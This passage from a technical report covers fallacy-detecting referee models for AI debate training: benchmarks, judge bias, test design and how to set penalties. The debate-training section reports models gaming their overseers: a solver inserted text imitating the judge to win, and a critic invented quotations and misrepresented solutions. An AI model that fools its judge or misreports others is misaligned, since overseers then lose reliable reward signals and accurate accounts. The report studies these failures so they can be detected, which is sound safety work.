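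General-purpose models had a similar weakness. Glockner and colleagues tested four of them on the 84 false claims and 100 true health claims from other datasets, asking whether each claim was true, first without evidence and then with the relevant passages. The table shows the percentage of claims that each model labeled true.

| Model | False claims, no evidence | False claims, with passages | True claims, no evidence | True claims, with passages |
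|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.6 | 27.4 | 49.7 | 55.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 38.9 | 47.3 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3 | 8.3 | 44.4 | 68.7 | 80.3 |
| Llama 2 | 0.0 | 23.8 | 29.7 | 58.7 |

Every model was more likely to accept a false claim about a real study when shown that study as evidence. GPT-4 also became worse at telling true claims from false ones. It accepted true claims 46 percentage points more often than false ones without evidence, but only 28 points more often with it. Some of the models may have memorized published fact-checks of the false claims, which would explain why they did so well without evidence. A model refereeing a new claim would have no fact-check to recall.

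Asking the models to look for fallacies didn't solve the problem. In a preliminary test, they reported fallacies in 85% to 99% of the false claims, but also in 78% to 99% of the true ones. The prompts asked which fallacies applied without asking whether there were any. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so a builder should repeat the tests with a current model.

### Faithfulness in retrieval-augmented debating

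*Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested newer models on a related question. In retrieval-augmented debates, each system argued against a simulated user and could search a collection of about 300,000 arguments for material to use in its replies. People then judged the replies from 20 debates on length, relevance, clarity and "quality", which meant whether the reply could be deduced from the arguments the system had retrieved.

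Teams also submitted automatic checkers that tried to reproduce these judgments. A baseline from the organisers that approved every reply had an F1 of 0.38 on the quality criterion. Its precision was 0.24 because people considered only 24% of the replies faithful. All 13 submitted checkers scored below the baseline, with a highest F1 of 0.30. The table converts some of the published precision and recall figures into approximate counts for 100 replies.

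| Checker | Faithful replies approved, of 24 | Unfaithful replies approved, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 24 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B, several steps | 14 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 39 |

All four submitted checkers in the table approved unfaithful replies at a higher rate than faithful ones. A referee using Gemini 2.5 Flash would have flagged about 12 of the 100 replies as unfaithful, about 8 of them wrongly.

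One possible reason is that the team using Gemini, GPT and Claude asked for all four scores in a single prompt. The organisers' own debating system repeated a retrieved claim word for word, so its replies were perfectly faithful but often irrelevant. A model that judged such a reply poor overall may have given it low scores on everything, while giving high scores to a fluent reply that went beyond its sources. Asking only about faithfulness might work better, but Kiesel and colleagues don't report testing this.

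The same caution applies to the competition's faithfulness scores for the debating systems. The winner, GPT-4.1, scored only 0.17, but an automatic checker produced that figure. Faithfulness is also a narrower criterion than honesty about evidence. A reply can be true without coming from the retrieved arguments, and those arguments can be wrong.

### Faults that need no source

Some problems with evidence are visible in the debater's words alone, such as "studies show" with no study named. The 25 types of fallacy in *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus* (Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues, 2025) include several of these problems, such as testimony without a source, an ambiguous source and an irrelevant authority. Annotators labelled 14 documents about COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and a train derailment in Ohio. For each type, they had to find specific elements in a clause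 and apply set tests to them.

Blodgett and colleagues wanted labels that needed little outside knowledge, so they dropped the ordinary straw man, which requires knowing the opponent's real position, and kept a narrower version that annotators could judge from the text. Pairs of annotators reached a kappa of 0.69 to 0.86 overall, and 0.47 to 0.72 excluding clauses that both considered free of fallacies.

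On three documents with 14 fallacies, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) correctly labelled one and o1 (December 2024) correctly labelled three. Their F1 scores for naming the fallacy were 0.05 and 0.08, far below the annotators' 0.59 to 0.73. Both models still had an overall F1 of about 0.90, because most clauses contain no fallacy and "none" is usually the correct label.

The comparison somewhat favors the annotators, because they agreed on the answer key together. But the researchers chose the models' prompt using one of the test documents, which should have helped the models. The three fallacies o1 found were two conspiracy theories and a supposed cover-up, so its successes are no reason to trust it with missing or ambiguous sources.

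### Which checks can run without a person

The table ranks the checks from most to least reliable. The order is a judgment, because no study has compared them all on the same debates.

| Check | Main weakness | Can it run without human review? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the quoted words appear in the source? | Ignores context | Yes, to mark quotations as verified or unverified |
| Does the cited document exist? | It may be irrelevant or misreported | Yes, if there is a reliable catalogue to search |
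| What surrounds the quotation? | The missing condition may be elsewhere | Yes, if the referee only displays the passage |
| Does the source support the debater's claim? | Models accept claims that only look supported | No |
| What false premise links the source to the claim? | Models may find a fault in accurate claims too | No, but a model can suggest one |
| Which fallacy is it? | Several labels may fit | No |

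The first three checks don't require a model to judge an argument. Showing the surrounding sentences especially helps with quotations taken out of context, because the judge can then notice the words "if the council also built bus lanes" without the referee accusing anyone. For the next two checks, a model could show a person the debater's claim, the passage and a premise that may be missing.

Before relying on a newer model for those two checks, a builder would need to test it on both accurate and false claims, preferably about the same studies. The false claims could come from MISSCIPlus, and someone who understands the research could write an accurate version of each, such as "chloroquine reduced infection in cell cultures".

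## Testing the referee on debates about values and strategy

Most of the tests so far give a detector a claim and a direct question about it. In a debate, nobody points to the suspicious sentence, and the dispute may be about values rather than facts. A detector that scores well on labelled snippets could still miss a straw man in the middle of an argument. Two benchmarks from 2026 test models in conversation, but neither uses the model as a referee.

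### Noticing a fallacy without being asked

*Beyond Detection* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, ACL, July 2026) introduced ISFallacy, a Chinese benchmark of about 50,000 scenarios. GPT-4 Turbo drafted conversations in which one character commits one of six fallacies, including the straw man, and three annotators corrected the drafts to produce 1,260 conversations, 210 for each fallacy. The researchers then combined each conversation with five relationships between the characters and eight personality traits, so the scenarios are variations on a much smaller set.

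The model plays the character who hears the fallacy. In the first stage, it just replies. In the second, an interviewer posing as a close friend asks whether the character will do what the other person wants, and why. Nobody mentions fallacies to the model. GPT-4 Turbo is given the fallacy in each conversation and grades the answers. A model gets credit if it says that the reasoning is faulty, names the fallacy or explains the fault. The grader agreed well with people on 1,200 sampled answers (kappa = 0.83).

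Niu and colleagues also asked the same models directly whether there was a fallacy and, if so, which one. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Detection F1 | Classification F1 | Noticed in first stage | Noticed in either stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1 | 49.7 | 11.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97.1 | 74.6 | 18.7% | 27.1% |
| GLM-4 | 74.6 | 63.5 | 14.0% | 31.8% |
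| Llama 3 70B | 92.6 | 66.5 | 29.4% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.3 | 78.5 | 36.0% | 52.7% |
| Mean | 88.5 | 66.6 | 22.0% | 34.2% |

The detection test probably contained no sound arguments, in which case its results don't measure false alarms, and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. I infer this from the table of scores. The paper reports the same figure for precision and recall, 94.29% for GPT-4 Turbo. F1 should then also be 94.29%, but the paper reports 97.06%. That is the F1 of a model with 94.29% recall and perfect precision (2 × 0.9429 / 1.9429), and the other four F1 scores fit the same pattern. Precision is automatically perfect when every test item is fallacious, and every ISFallacy conversation contains a fallacy by design.

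On that reading, the models flagged 80.5% of the fallacies on average when asked, and noticed 34.2% when not asked. The gap is still large, but part of it comes from the definition of noticing. In one conversation, a character proposes teaching philosophy in high schools, and another replies that people without a philosophical education can hardly judge the matter. The model kept defending the proposal and ignored the personal attack. Niu and colleagues count this as a failure to notice, although the attack did not change the model's position and ignoring an insult is often sensible.

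They give results on straw men for every model except DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 21.9% of them, GPT-4 Turbo 25.7%, GLM-4 30.0% and Llama 3 70B 37.6%. Each figure is close to that model's average over the six fallacies.

One of the published straw men shows how debatable the labels can be. A father wants to limit his son's time online to an hour a day because too much of it harms the boy's studies and health. The son replies that his father makes it sound as if he only plays games and watches videos online, when he often uses the internet for homework and classes. The father never said that, so the label is defensible. But the son's need to do homework online is a good objection to the limit his father proposed, and it still holds when the father's actual words replace the son's version. Under the comparison procedure for debates, a referee should let this reply pass.

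### Resisting a fallacious argument

The second benchmark, LoFa, measures whether fallacies change a model's answer. According to *Truth or Sophistry?*, it has 1,952 factual questions and about 19,500 fallacious arguments for wrong answers. The model first has to answer a question correctly and then avoid giving in when someone merely asserts the wrong answer. Only then does it face up to three arguments that use the same fallacy, and it answers the question again after each one. Its resistance score is

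resistance = (questions not answered wrongly after three arguments) / (questions that passed both checks)

An answer of "don't know" counts as resistance. One question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The straw man argument is that people who answer "oxygen" are thinking of air and water, but the question is about solid rock.

The table gives the average over four sets of questions. The researchers ran the OpenAI models between May and July 2025, and all six models are now old.

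| Model | Resistance to straw men | Resistance to all ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85% | 89% |

Straw men were more effective than the average fallacy against every model. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its resistance to them by 13 points on one set of questions, the largest gain for any fallacy.

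The distortion may not explain the whole effect, because the argument writers also used invented facts that another model supplied. The false evidence, rather than the straw man, may have persuaded a model. The bare assertion in the second check is too short to rule this out. An equally long argument with the same invented facts but no fallacy would be a better control.

The LoFa researchers also chose to leave out questions of opinion, such as whether the school day should be longer, which an earlier study had used. They argue that a model that changes its answer to such a question may only have moved from one reasonable view to another, so the change doesn't show that a fallacy misled it.

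### Why the referee has an easier task

A referee's task is to look for straw men, and it has no character to play or friendship to protect. ISFallacy offers some evidence that this helps. On a sample of 540 conversations, GPT-4 Turbo detected 25.6% of the fallacies when it had no particular personality, 59.6% when the prompt made its character critical, and 4.8% when the prompt made its character insecure. The critical character also increased the number of straw men detected from 27 to 49 out of 90.

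The referee also doesn't have to know who is right, whereas a model in LoFa has to stick to the correct answer through three attacks. A referee that didn't know what the Earth's crust is made of could still see that the other side never mentioned air or water.

Low scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a referee would miss straw men. But the task is easier only in terms of recall. The critical character might also have objected to sound arguments, and ISFallacy can't test this because it contains none.

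Tone may also affect how well a referee detects fallacies. GPT-4 Turbo detected 38.5% of the fallacies in scenes of conflict and 17.9% in scenes where the characters were looking for a compromise. Most debates are closer to conflict, but a debater can make a distortion sound friendly, as in "I think we both accept that this is really a ban." A test for referees should include some friendly distortions.

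### Models as judges of questions without agreed answers

Any preference the referee has between the two sides could affect what it flags, even though it doesn't choose a winner. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) studied such preferences in five models. They collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, US policy disputes and matters of taste. Where they had data on people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support.

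The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions directly and could call them debatable. They took sides much more often when they acted as judges. In one test, a judge compared two short written cases and could declare a tie. In another, it scored each case separately, and equal scores counted as neutral. The table gives the percentage of neutral verdicts.

| Model | Policy disputes, compared | Policy disputes, scored separately | Moral dilemmas, compared | Moral dilemmas, scored separately |
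|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.3 | 18.3 | 3.1 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o | 18.3 | 22.7 | 38.8 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.3 | 31.7 | 0.8 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 26.0 | 3.1 | 31.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.0 | 30.3 | 14.0 | 20.9 |

A referee can choose a winner without being biased, since one case may be better written than the other. But the results depended heavily on the format. When Claude 3.5 Haiku compared the two cases on the moral dilemmas, it almost never called a tie, yet when it read them separately, it gave them equal scores 60% of the time.

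Some of the preferences also followed a pattern. Radharapu and colleagues report that judges often favoured saving more lives in moral dilemmas and answered "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence. The judges relied on constitutional precedent when asked whether children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants should be citizens.

The researchers also had models debate for three rounds before a judge, and concluded that judges keep their initial stance regardless of which models are debating. Their evidence is only that a judge's share of ties hardly changed when different models argued the case. A judge could call the same share of ties and still pick different winners.

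None of these findings measures what a referee flags, so a builder has to test whether a referee biased against road charges is more likely to accept "ban" as a fair description of one. The referee's prompt should still include an answer such as "unclear from the transcript", because GPT-4o seldom took a neutral position unless the prompt offered one.

### Whether debate corrects the judge

In a 2025 study of moral dilemmas, Carro, Mester and colleagues could count how often each side won, but not how often the judges were right. Their October 2026 paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used factual claims instead. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic airliners. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a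 statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
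| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People improved the most but still finished well behind most of the models. The larger models' training data probably included the facts, so those models had fewer mistakes to correct. The human percentages are consistent with 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. With so few judges, the final score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the 50% they would have got by guessing is within range.

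Carro and colleagues also told some models to start from a false belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers point out that they told models both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it for good reasons. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

These results don't directly apply to debates about values, where a researcher can record that a judge changed her mind but not whether she moved closer to the truth. A developer can still test a referee on such debates if the answer key records which restatements are accurate rather than which side is right.

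### Planting straw men in full debates

None of these studies tested a referee, so a builder has to construct the test. It should use debates by the models that the referee will supervise, on the kinds of questions they will argue about. The builder picks a turn in which one debater restates the other's position, then writes two versions of that turn.

Suppose the first debater has proposed the £5 morning charge, with exemptions for disabled drivers and delivery vans. The replies could be:

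- **Straw man:** "My opponent wants to ban cars from the centre. A nurse whose shift starts at eight would lose her way to work. That is a cruel price for faster buses."
- **Fair restatement:** "My opponent wants to charge cars to enter the centre. A nurse whose shift starts at eight would lose £1,250 a year. That is a cruel price for faster buses."

The two replies are about the same length and equally forceful, and both end with the same harsh judgment. If the fair replies were milder, a referee could score well by flagging hostility. These pairs serve the same purpose as the matched negatives for other fallacies, and the builder should check them for the same kinds of wording that could give away the answer.

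The planted straw men should also vary. Some should exaggerate the opponent's position, and others should weaken it, replace it or quote it selectively. Some should attack the previous turn, and others a proposal from ten turns earlier.

The debates about strategy should include fair replies that make gloomy forecasts, such as "This charge will end up as a ban," and those about values should include replies that describe the opponent's priorities. "He thinks faster buses are worth charging a nurse £1,250 a year" is harsh but close to what the proposal implies, whereas nothing in the proposal supports "He doesn't care about nurses." Raters will probably find these cases harder to judge than a reply that misdescribes a fee as a ban, which is a reason to include plenty of them.

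The builder should run each pair twice, once as two isolated turns and once inside the full debate. Suppose a referee tells 80 of 100 pairs apart in isolation but only 55 in full debates. It can compare two texts reasonably well, so it is probably failing to find the right passage. Running the full debates again with the original proposal highlighted would test this. If the score recovers, the builder should improve the search for earlier statements before changing anything else.

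Most debates in the test should contain no planted straw man, because a referee needs to be able to read a whole debate and flag nothing. If the referee wrongly flags 5% of fair restatements and each debate contains ten, about 40% of clean debates would have at least one false flag (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. Debaters may also produce straw men that nobody planted, so people should read every unexpected flag before counting it as an error.

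### Asking the original speaker

The person who writes a straw man for the test knows what it was meant to distort, but it may turn out to be fair, and a restatement meant to be fair may contain a mistake. The original speaker is well placed to notice either problem, so whoever builds the test can show him the restatement and ask whether he accepts it as his position.

If the speaker is a model, the builder can ask it whether a restatement is accurate while the debate is still in its context. Its answer may depend on the prompt, since a change of personality affected GPT-4 Turbo so much in ISFallacy. An agreeable model might accept a distortion that a critical one would reject. The builder should try several wordings of the prompt and include some restatements with known answers, such as a close paraphrase and an obvious distortion. If the model rejects the paraphrase or accepts the distortion,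 the builder should give its other answers little weight.

The main objection to this step is that speakers may disown fair but damaging restatements. Suppose the first debater says, "Anyone who can't afford the charge can take the bus," and the second replies, "He expects people who can't pay to leave their cars at home." The restatement is fair but sounds harsh, so the first debater may deny having said it. If his denial determined the answer key, the key would record a straw man, and a referee that read the transcript correctly would be scored as wrong.

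The objection is right about rejections, which on their own are weak evidence of a straw man, but it has much less force against acceptances. When a speaker accepts a restatement that hurts his case, he does so against his own interest, so his acceptance is good evidence that the restatement is fair. A test for false alarms needs restatements like these, which are damaging but fair. Acceptance of a flattering restatement is weak evidence of fairness, since a debater may be glad to adopt an improved version of his argument.

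The builder can also make it harder for a speaker to disown a fair restatement of his argument. He should see it in a list with several others, before he sees the criticism that follows, so that he is less able to guess which ones will hurt him. If he rejects one, he should have to quote the words it gets wrong and write a correct version, which other people can check against the transcript.

A correction applies only to what the other debater says afterwards. If a debater plainly proposed a ban and later explains that he meant a fee, his opponent's earlier attack on the ban was still fair.

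Human raters then judge the same restatements without knowing his answer, which gives four groups.

| | Raters call it fair | Raters call it distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker accepts it | Count as fair, especially if it is damaging | Check whether the speaker missed something or prefers the new version |
| Speaker rejects it | Keep as a separate group of disowned restatements | Count as a straw man |

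Restatements that the speaker disowns but the raters accept should get their own score rather than be thrown out. A referee that flags most of them may be ruling for whoever complains, and debaters could exploit that once flags affect their rewards.

### Using several human raters

Readers often disagree about whether a restatement is fair, so five or more raters would be better than one. Each should judge whether the first speaker's words commit him to the position the reply attributes to him, without knowing which version the builder meant to be fair.

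Raters should work alone at first. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of several human judges, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. In a separate condition, people read the debate and then discussed it. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The people in these experiments chose between factual claims, so the figures may differ for restatements, but they don't justify paying for a discussion.

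Requiring raters to agree could make them less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority, and minority judges who were right were no less likely to change. Copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for several independent people.

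Raters should also say how confident they are. Human judges in the study were correct in 61.3% of all their verdicts after the debate, and in 74.0% of those they gave with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A builder could base the referee's main score on exchanges where most raters are confident and report results for the others separately.

A majority vote doesn't remove a bias that most raters share. For a debate about road charges, the builder should recruit equal numbers of supporters and opponents, ask for their own views only after they have finished rating, and count the two groups' votes separately. If most people in both groups call a reply a straw man, the label is fairly reliable. If the groups disagree, the reply belongs with the contested cases, where a careful referee should answer "unclear".

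### Swapping the sides

A referee could do well on all of this and still treat one side more strictly. To check for this bias, the builder writes each exchange twice, reversing the political direction in the second version.

Suppose the city already charges drivers £5. In one version, a debater proposes raising the charge to £8, and her opponent replies that she wants to drive every car out of the centre. In the other, she proposes cutting it to £2, and her opponent replies that she wants to let cars take over the centre. The wording is otherwise as similar as possible. Each version also needs a fair reply, such as "She wants drivers to pay more" in the first and "She wants drivers to pay less" in the second.

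Suppose the referee reads 100 of these pairs of straw men, with the following results.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Flags both straw men | 60 |
| Flags neither | 16 |
| Flags only the one against raising the charge | 18 |
| Flags only the one against cutting it | 6 |

The referee catches 78% of the straw men against higher charges and 66% of those against lower ones. The 76 pairs with the same result on both sides give no information about bias. In 18 of the other 24, the referee catches only the straw man against higher charges, which favours the supporter of higher charges. An unbiased referee would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably real. The builder should do the same count for the fair replies, because a bias there means more false accusations against debaters on one side.

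The two versions will rarely be equally distorted. "Drive every car out" may be a worse distortion of an £8 charge than "let cars take over" is of a £2 charge. Raters from both political groups can score how serious each distortion is, and the builder can drop pairs with clearly unequal scores. A cleaner check is to keep the text the same and swap only the labels, such as "Debater A" and "Debater B" or the names of two political parties. Any change in the flags must come from the labels or from random variation, which the builder can measure by running the referee on the same text twice. But this check can't detect a bias for or against the policies themselves.

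Averages can also hide biases that cancel out. A referee might protect supporters of higher charges in debates about transport and opponents of higher taxes in debates about the economy. The builder should report each topic separately, and can also measure the model's own preferences by having it judge the two sides in both orders, as Radharapu and colleagues did with their debates. This should happen in a separate session from its refereeing. If the model, as referee, flags more of the replies that attack the side it preferred, its view of the question is probably affecting its flags. This test would also catch a preference that doesn't fit any party, such as one for saving the largest number of lives.

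If the referee turns out to be biased, the builder could show it only the original proposal and the restatement, without the arguments for and against. The referee would then see less material that could trigger its bias, but it may also miss context that shows a restatement is fair. The builder would have to repeat the side-swap test and the test in full debates on new exchanges not used in the redesign.

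## Using the referee's flags in training

A referee that passes these tests can improve how debaters argue only if its flags change what training rewards. The closest precedent is *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (Mouchel, Paul and colleagues, 2024), which trained two small models to write single arguments, rather than debates, with fewer fallacies. Both models are long out of date, but anyone building such a system today would face many of the same problems.

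### Training models to avoid fallacies

Mouchel and colleagues started with 1,968 short arguments from ExplaGraphs, a dataset in which each argument supports or opposes a stated position. ChatGPT wrote four fallacious arguments on the same topic as each original. This produced 7,872 pairs, with the original as the preferred argument and the fallacious one as the rejected argument. The fallacies covered LOGIC's 13 types in about the same proportions as that dataset. In one rejected argument, the writer knows a successful person who smoked cannabis and concludes that everyone who smokes it will succeed.

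Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B first learned to imitate the ExplaGraphs arguments. They were then trained on the pairs with fallacy-informed preference optimization (FIPO), which adds together two losses (numbers that training is meant to reduce).

total loss = preference loss + λ × classification loss

The preference loss comes from an existing method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO). For each pair, it is

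preference loss = −log σ(β log P(preferred) − β log P(rejected)) − log P(preferred)

P is the probability the model gives an argument, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first part shrinks as the model favours the preferred argument more strongly over the rejected one. The second part shrinks as the preferred argument becomes more likely, regardless of the rejected one, which keeps the model close to the good examples.

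CPO treats all fallacies alike, so Mouchel and colleagues attached a small classifier to the model. The classifier predicts which fallacy an argument contains, if any, from the model's internal state at the end of the argument.

classification loss = −w₀ log P(no fallacy, for the preferred argument) − wₖ log P(fallacy k, for the rejected argument)

The weight wₖ is the share of pairs that contain fallacy k, and w₀ equals the smallest of those shares, so mistakes about common fallacies count for more than mistakes about rare ones. The constant λ sets the weight of the whole classification loss. Mouchel and colleagues tried λ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and chose 0.3. At 0.1 the fallacy rate hardly improved, while higher values reduced fallacies but made the arguments worse.

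The table gives the percentage of 400 new arguments that GPT-4 labelled as fallacious.

| Training | Llama-2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 34.5 | 32.5 |
| CPO | 28 | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning with a fallacy classifier | 26 | 29 |
| FIPO | 17 | 19.5 |

FIPO roughly halved Llama-2's fallacy rate. Argument quality doesn't seem to have suffered, since people preferred FIPO's arguments 46% of the time and the imitation-only model's 23% of the time.

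The reinforcement learning result is more relevant to a referee because a separate classifier scored whatever the model wrote. That classifier distinguished the preferred arguments from the rejected ones with over 95% accuracy, yet rewarding the models with its scores lowered their fallacy rates by only 8.5 and 3.5 points. One possible reason is that the classifier learned to recognise ChatGPT's style as well as its fallacies, since ChatGPT wrote all the rejected arguments and none of the preferred ones.

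FIPO's improvement was also limited to some types of fallacy. Llama-2's faulty generalizations fell from 27.5% of arguments to 7%, but all other fallacies together rose from 7% to 10%. Faulty generalization was the most common type in the training pairs, so it had the largest weight. On 100 topics from another collection, Debatepedia, FIPO reduced the overall fallacy rate from 58% to 45%, but faulty generalizations rose from 17% to 18%. A builder who penalises straw men should check whether debaters have switched to another kind of fallacy or misrepresentation, and whether the improvement extends to new topics.

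Another doubt is how accurate GPT-4's labels are. Mouchel and colleagues checked them by asking three crowd workers per argument whether they agreed with the label. The majority agreed with GPT-4 95.5% of the time. But when workers had to choose the labels themselves for 200 arguments, a majority chose the same label for only 47% of them. People may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen, so the 95.5% probably overstates GPT-4's accuracy.

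GPT-4 reported no fallacies of extension, the LOGIC class closest to the straw man, in the trained models' arguments. This is unsurprising, because each model wrote a single argument with no opponent to misrepresent.

Prompting may be an easier way to get this result than training. In an earlier test on 100 topics, Mouchel and colleagues used a prompt that defined fallacies, gave two examples and told Llama-2 to avoid fallacies. The model's fallacy rate fell from 55% to 21% without training. However, experiments with debate suggest that such instructions may stop working when a model has an incentive to ignore them.

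### Debate training without a referee

In the mathematics experiment that Kenton and colleagues reported in August 2026, a solver trained without a critic learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that imitated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one.

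Only the rules on length and output format affected reward, so no rule penalised a critic for misrepresenting a solution. One version of the critic's prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" by confirming correct solutions and attacking only important flaws. This critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, and it ended up behaving just like a critic told to attack. In another experiment, a solver told to give wrong answers also learned to ignore its instruction, because correct answers won more often.

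Misrepresentation appeared when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. In debates without a rebuttal, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Kenton and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it is direct evidence that training can produce the kind of misrepresentation a referee would look for. They also warn that judges may find persuasive but unsound arguments harder to recognise on subjective questions than in mathematics.

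In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, Elasky and colleagues measured whether a critic helped a judge label answers correctly. They didn't train any models on those labels, and they didn't test rules of conduct or penalise unfair arguments either. Their results are more useful for deciding whether to show a flag to the judge.

Unfair arguments may also persuade people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative rhetoric moved the verdicts of 369 people towards the side using it by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The effect of fallacies alone was about 7 points and was not statistically significant.

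### How large a penalty needs to be

The best detector on the base text in Touché (2026) had a recall of 0.783 and a false-positive rate of 0.169. These rates don't cover straw men. A builder could use them to illustrate how to calculate a penalty, but would need to replace them with rates measured on straw men in real debates.

Suppose 10% of turns contain a straw man. In 1,000 turns, the referee would flag 78 of the 100 straw men and 152 of the 900 fair turns. Only 78 of its 230 flags, or 34%, would be right.

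A penalty can still discourage straw men, because a debater who uses one gets flagged more often than a debater who doesn't. Let *p* be the penalty for a flag, measured in wins, so that a penalty of 0.1 costs as much reward as a 10-point drop in the chance of winning. Suppose a straw man adds 7 points to that chance. This is only an assumption, taken from the uncertain estimate above for a mixture of fallacies. The average effect on the debater's reward is then

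- for a straw man: 0.07 − 0.783*p*
- for a fair turn: −0.169*p*

The fair turn is the better choice when

*p* > 0.07 / (0.783 − 0.169) ≈ 0.11

A penalty just above 0.11 of a win would therefore be enough, and a fair debater would lose about 0.02 per turn. If a straw man added 15 points instead of 7, the penalty would have to exceed 0.24.

The result also depends on the gap between recall and the false-positive rate. If a referee flagged fair turns as often as straw men, no penalty would work. The gap is likely to be smallest for forceful but fair rebuttals, which restate the opponent's position in order to attack it, just as a straw man does. Suppose the referee flags 60% of them, about the rate at which Singh and colleagues' CoCoLoFa detector flagged sound arguments that shared a scheme with a fallacy. The penalty must then exceed

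0.07 / (0.783 − 0.60) ≈ 0.38

At that level, a fair debater loses about 0.23 of a win (0.60 × 0.38) for each forceful rebuttal, which is more than three times the assumed benefit of a straw man.

The table compares three kinds of turn under both penalties, on the simplifying assumption that the two kinds of fair turn are equally persuasive.

| Turn | Effect on chance of winning | Chance of a flag | Net effect with a penalty of 0.11 | Net effect with a penalty of 0.38 |
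|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw man | +0.07 | 0.783 | −0.02 | −0.23 |
| Forceful, fair rebuttal | 0 | 0.60 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| Ordinary fair turn | 0 | 0.169 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

With the smaller penalty, a debater does better by using a straw man than by making a forceful rebuttal. The larger penalty removes that advantage but makes both choices much worse than an ordinary turn. A forceful rebuttal would have to add about 16 points to the chance of winning to be worth the risk. Many honest rebuttals won't add that much, so the debater would learn to stop making them.

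Improving the referee can solve this problem, but changing the penalty can't. If the referee flagged 30% of forceful rebuttals instead of 60%, a penalty of about 0.15 would be enough, and a fair debater would lose only 0.04 per rebuttal. The builder should measure the referee's false-positive rate on forceful replies in full debates, calculate the penalty from that rate, and improve the referee if the penalty is too high.

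The builder also has to decide whether the reward that a flagged debater loses goes to the opponent. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver did not receive the reward that the critic lost for exceeding the word limit. A referee's penalty should probably work the same way. If the opponent received the lost reward, he would benefit whenever the other debater appeared to misrepresent him, and he could describe his own proposal vaguely so that almost any restatement of it looked wrong.

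### Why the pattern of errors matters

Suppose the referee makes its mistakes at random, so that every fair turn has the same 16.9% chance of a flag. It would flag about 169 of 1,000 fair turns, give or take 12, and about 783 of 1,000 straw men, give or take 13. Some fair debaters would be unlucky, but no fair way of arguing would be riskier than another. Over many debates, the difference would be clear enough for the debater to learn to avoid straw men. The random errors would mostly add noise, which would slow that learning.

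Systematic errors affect particular kinds of turn. If the referee usually flags rebuttals that mention harm to poor people, the debater learns to leave poor people out, even when the harm is real. More training makes this worse because the same error recurs in every batch of debates. Systematic misses are harmful too. If the referee catches exaggerations but not straw men that weaken a position, a debater can learn to describe an opponent's strong evidence as "some evidence" and keep the advantage this gives it.

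Repeating the check helps with only one of these problems. A builder could run the referee several times on each turn and average the results, as Kenton and colleagues did with their judge's votes. But if the model misreads a certain kind of rebuttal every time, averaging won't correct the mistake.

Even if the referee's errors are random, they can teach debaters to avoid describing the opponent's position, because the referee can't flag a turn for misrepresenting a position it doesn't describe. One remedy is to require each reply to state the position it answers.

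### Measuring accuracy again during training

Error rates measured before training may not hold once flags affect reward, because debaters then have a reason to find distortions that the referee misses. The solver's imitation of the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows how quickly a model can find such a weakness, and a referee kept fixed during training could have similar weaknesses.

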